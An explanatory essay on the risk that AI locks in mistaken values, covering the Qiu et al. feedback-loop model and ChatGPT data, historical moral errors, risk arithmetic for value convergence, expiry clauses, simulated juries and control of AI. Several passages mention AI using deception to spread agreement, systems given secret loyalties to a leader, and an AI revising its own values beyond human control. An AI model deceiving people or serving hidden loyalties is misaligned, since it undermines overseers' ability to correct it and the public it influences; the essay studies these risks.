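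Hanson's examples show that lasting a long time isn't enough to keep values from changing. But AI might make it possible to consult a perfect copy of a society's founders and undo every change they disliked, which no city has ever been able to do. A stronger reason to doubt lock-in is that developers can't yet make AI systems follow rules reliably for a day, let alone a thousand years. Still, an error could be terrible without lasting forever, as with slavery, which persisted for millennia even without AI.

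### Models that learn from people who learn from models

People might also lock in a mistake without anyone planning it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests this could happen because AI models learn from what people say, influence what people think, and then learn from people again.

In the paper's mathematical model, everyone is trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements, tells the AI their current estimate and receives a summary of everyone's estimates. They treat this summary as independent evidence, although it includes their own estimate. So they count their estimate twice, report the result to the AI and hear it back again.

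The outcome depends on how much people and the AI trust each other. Let *n* be the number of people, *a* the weight the AI gives to each person's report, and *b* the weight each person gives to the AI, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. Each time an opinion goes to the AI and back, its total weight in the population is multiplied by *n* × *a* × *b*. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, this product is 1. If the product is below 1, old opinions fade and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If *a* rises to 0.2, the product is 2, and the weight of old opinions doubles with every round trip. New evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so it can't outweigh them, and people become more and more certain of a wrong answer.

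Even a billion users may not push an AI past the threshold because, as Qiu and colleagues note, trust in each person may fall as the group grows. If the AI averaged its users' reports, *a* would be 1/*n* and the product would equal *b*, so people would get stuck only if they trusted the AI more than themselves. The model also assumes that the question has a correct answer, as a question about an excavation date does, but people dispute whether every question about values has one.

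In a simulation, 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions taken from Reddit, on topics such as whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model, which got its views from them. On all four topics, their opinions ended up bunched near one extreme. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, and the copies received no new evidence that might have corrected it.

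Qiu and colleagues also examined about 838,000 real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in people's messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downward in all three cases they could test in which a new version replaced an old one. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

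This fits experiments that found people's writing is less varied when they use AI. But it is weak evidence of lock-in, because what people type into a chatbot may not show what they believe, and the researchers don't know why the drops occurred. They suggest experiments in which a browser extension changes chatbots' answers for randomly chosen users.

### What would someone in 1700 have locked in?

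If an AI in 1700 had persuaded everyone to adopt the best European opinion of the day, it would probably have taught that wives must obey their husbands, that Christians may own Africans, and that the state should punish blasphemy. Even John Locke, a famous defender of toleration, thought governments should not tolerate atheists.

A few people already opposed slavery. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against it, but the Quaker meetings that received the protest took no action. An AI that aimed for agreement would have had reason to persuade those four men to drop their protest. Decades later the Quaker Benjamin Lay campaigned against slavery so fiercely that his fellow Quakers disowned him. Schliesser's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) describes the abolitionism that Lay inspired as MacAskill's key example of successful moral campaigning. Abolition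 might easily not have happened when it did. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) reports that MacAskill and the historian Christopher Brown both think it required committed individuals as well as the right historical moment.

Our own values might contain errors just as serious. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* quotes the philosophers Krister Bykvist, Toby Ord and MacAskill, who write that every past generation committed tremendous wrongs because of false moral views. It would be surprising if our generation were the first to avoid doing so.

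History would look like progress even if values had changed at random, so the fact that people seem to have corrected many of those errors doesn't show that today's consensus is probably close to the truth. Suppose a society's values wander like the two random walkers, with no tendency to improve. Values from 300 years ago will typically be √3, or about 1.7, times as far from today's as values from 100 years ago. Someone who judges the past by today's values will therefore see steady improvement leading up to the present. People in 1700, judging by their own values, could have seen steady improvement leading up to their time.

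Some moral progress may still be real. APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) argues that we can judge a change to be progress if we have a plausible standard and good evidence that the change met it. Abolition easily meets the standard of protecting people's vital interests, and former slaves could say from experience which condition was worse. But correcting one error doesn't show how many remain, and people also commit new ones. The Atlantic slave trade and the Holocaust were new evils that new technology and organisation helped make possible, as noted in an argument published on Reason's Volokh Conspiracy blog.

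The philosopher Michael Smith has taken past moral agreement as evidence for moral realism, because argument helped end disagreements that once seemed as entrenched as today's. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* replies that this inference depends on how people came to agree, and some may have agreed under pressure, as the Mormons did over polygamy.

An AI would also have trouble finding a consensus to lock in, because countries' values have been moving apart. *The Great Global Divergence of Values* attributes this mainly to rapid change in the West, so an AI has little reason to assume that Western values have finished changing.

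### How much risk of error would peace be worth?

It might still be worth risking a permanent mistake to prevent a war that would kill everyone. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) models the expected value of the future simply as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future will be if it does. The same model can show how large a risk of error would be acceptable.

Suppose a war that ends everything has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance of surviving a century is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If value convergence halved the yearly risk, that chance would rise to about 61%. But convergence might also lock in a mistake. Let *L* be the expected fraction of the future's value lost this way, taking into account the chance that no mistake is locked in. Convergence is worthwhile if 0.61 × (1 − *L*) is greater than 0.37, which means *L* must be below about 40%. A 50%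 chance of locking in values that wasted 80% of the future would put *L* at that limit.

If the yearly risk is only 0.1%, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the century, and halving the risk raises that to 95%. Convergence is then worthwhile only if *L* is below about 5%, so a 10% chance of wasting half the future would be too much. MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%. If it were exactly 80% and war were the only danger, the limit on *L* would be about 11%.

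These figures assume that the yearly risk stays constant, that convergence halves it from the first year, that the war leaves nothing of value behind, and that convergence has no effect on the danger after the century ends. They also ignore any harm from the AI's methods, such as deception. Over a thousand years instead of a hundred, even a 0.1% yearly risk would leave only a 37% chance of survival, which would put the limit back at about 40%. On the other hand, values that led to endless torture could make the future worse than extinction, so *L* could be more than 100%.

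The 40% limit for a 1% yearly risk also assumes that no other civilisation would follow ours. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another intelligent species would evolve on Earth if most other mammals survived, and somewhat likely that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the cosmos. If their civilisations would be as good as ours, Forethought estimates that preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than it seems. The limit would then fall to about 10%.

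The most doubtful assumption is that convergence would halve the risk. The evidence on wars between states doesn't come close to showing this. A method that halved the risk without changing anyone's values would give the same 61% chance of survival with no added risk of a locked-in mistake, so it would be better than both convergence and doing nothing. Even a less effective method might match convergence. If convergence had an *L* of 10%, a method that left values alone would only need to cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, which better guarantees and monitoring might do. Convergence looks attractive mainly if such methods have failed or could achieve very little.

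### Lock-in through conflict

The calculation so far leaves out the risk that disagreement could itself lead to lock-in. A war might end with one side conquering the world and imposing its values permanently. MacAskill thinks conquest may well be the most likely way for a single value system to become dominant.

The danger that a victor would lock in its values strengthens the case for convergence. Suppose this danger reduces the future's expected value by 20% if humanity survives without convergence. At a 1% yearly risk of a final war, convergence would then be worthwhile as long as the expected loss from convergence itself was below about 52%, instead of 40%.

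Even a war that nobody won could leave people with worse values. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) predicts that the survivors of a global catastrophe would be less trusting, less impartial and less open to new moral ideas. It also warns that such a war could destroy existing democracies.

Rivals could also entrench their values without fighting. If new weapons made defence much easier than attack, each power could hold its territory indefinitely and teach its own people whatever it liked. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that fanatics might permanently control part of the universe this way. An AI that faithfully served a ruler like Stalin would make this worse. An AI that worked out what fanatics would want after long reflection might not help, because some might still not change their minds.

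Fear that someone else will lock in their values may itself cause war. If each of two powers expects whichever builds advanced AI first to impose its values forever, both have reason to cut corners on safety or attack early. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, MacAskill argues that assuring everyone that lock-in won't happen would remove this pressure. Each power would need to be confident that the other couldn't impose its values, but the two wouldn't need to share values.

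AI might help prevent conflict by enforcing a treaty. Forethought suggests that two countries could build their military and police AI to obey the same agreement, and inspect each other's systems to confirm that they do. The inspections would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work than anyone has today. The treaty could also become a form of lock-in if it bound later generations to borders or laws that had become unjust.

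### Keeping mistakes reversible

A mistake that people can undo does much less harm than a permanent one, so keeping convergence reversible reduces *L*. One way to do this is to set expiry dates. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth "belongs always to the living generation". Forethought recommends similar clauses for major laws and institutions in the age of AI. It cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, and negotiations for a permanent arrangement began five years later.

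An expiry date gives people a chance to reconsider the AI adviser's mandate, but it can't make them want to. If the adviser has taught both communities for 19 years, they may renew the mandate without much thought. The councils could let it lapse unless a majority in each community votes to renew it. They could also invite people whom the adviser hasn't taught to argue against renewal.

Such people will exist only if the councils protect minorities who refuse the adviser. Families who kept their old beliefs and ran their own schools would preserve what Mill wanted from dissenters, a living alternative to compare with the majority's way of life. But a protected minority may also keep its children from hearing other views, so its members need a right to leave.

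Schliesser quotes the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who thinks that our basic interest is in "not being forced to embrace" ends we find repugnant, more than in choosing our own. A right to leave protects this interest even for people who never use it, but leaving requires money, information and somewhere else to go. If an AI brought the whole world to one view, this right would be useless, because people would find the same schools and laws wherever they moved.

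Another option is to keep updating the values an AI follows. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that researchers had built powerful AI in 1956 and aligned it with the values of the time. If people used it as widely as today's language models, it would keep imposing values that many now find repressive. She proposes that an AI suggest several answers and a simulated "jury" vote on them. Each juror is a small model of one real person's preferences, and models of new people regularly replace the older ones.

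She tested the idea with invented jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. On questions about gender equality and marriage, juries from the three centuries chose different answers. On gender equality, a jury drawn evenly from all three chose the 16th-century answer under two voting rules and the 20th-century answer under two others, so whoever picked the voting rule would have decided the question.

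Freedman also calculates how far such a jury could lag behind the public. If values shift by at most *d* each year and the jury includes equal numbers recruited in each of the last *w* years, the lag adds an error of at most (*w* − 1)*d*/2. With ten years of jurors, that is at most four and a half years' worth of change. But jurors who grew up with the adviser might approve what it had taught them, completing the loop that Qiu and colleagues describe.

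Forethought would prefer an AI that is uncertain about morality and tries to find out what is good. An AI with slightly wrong methods of moral reasoning might eventually correct itself, whereas one with slightly wrong values would probably try to preserve them. Forethought doubts that companies will build such systems, because they want their models to make predictable judgments and avoid controversy. An AI that revised its own values might also be harder for people to control.

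All these safeguards need somebody to enforce them, which leads to what MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox, where some institutions have to be permanent to prevent a more complete lock-in. He hopes for a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which humanity is safe from disaster and can debate how to live before doing anything irreversible. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to protect this debate could also impose its own values. This is a serious objection to giving one authority broad power over how ideas compete, but a weaker one to a narrow rule, such as a right to leave that several independent courts can enforce.

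### Who controls the AI

Expiry dates and rights also depend on whoever controls the AI. Forethought describes how the builders of a superintelligence might become something like a world government. They would have to decide whose orders or which constitution it followed. Unless they arranged otherwise, their governing board would probably have the final say when the constitution was unclear. If the AI soon did nearly all the world's work, that board might decide what happened to everyone else.

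The essay draws on work by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar to warn that a leader could make AI systems loyal to himself instead of to an institution, or give them secret loyalties that nobody could detect. A small group might also keep the most powerful systems for itself. To reduce these risks, governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, and require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. Developers could limit even their senior executives' access to the systems. Several countries might build the most powerful AI together, although an alliance of governments could agree to entrench itself.

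Schliesser objects that even well-meaning reformers have no authority to decide which values will guide the future. When MacAskill writes about what "we" should do, he seems to be legislating for humanity without anyone's consent. The objection is stronger against an AI company that tries to make people agree, because it can act without first persuading a parliament.

The two councils might therefore let each side switch the adviser off, and require both to approve any change to its instructions. Neither community could then turn it against the other. But the company that built it could still use a single software update to change what the adviser taught both communities, and the councils might never notice.
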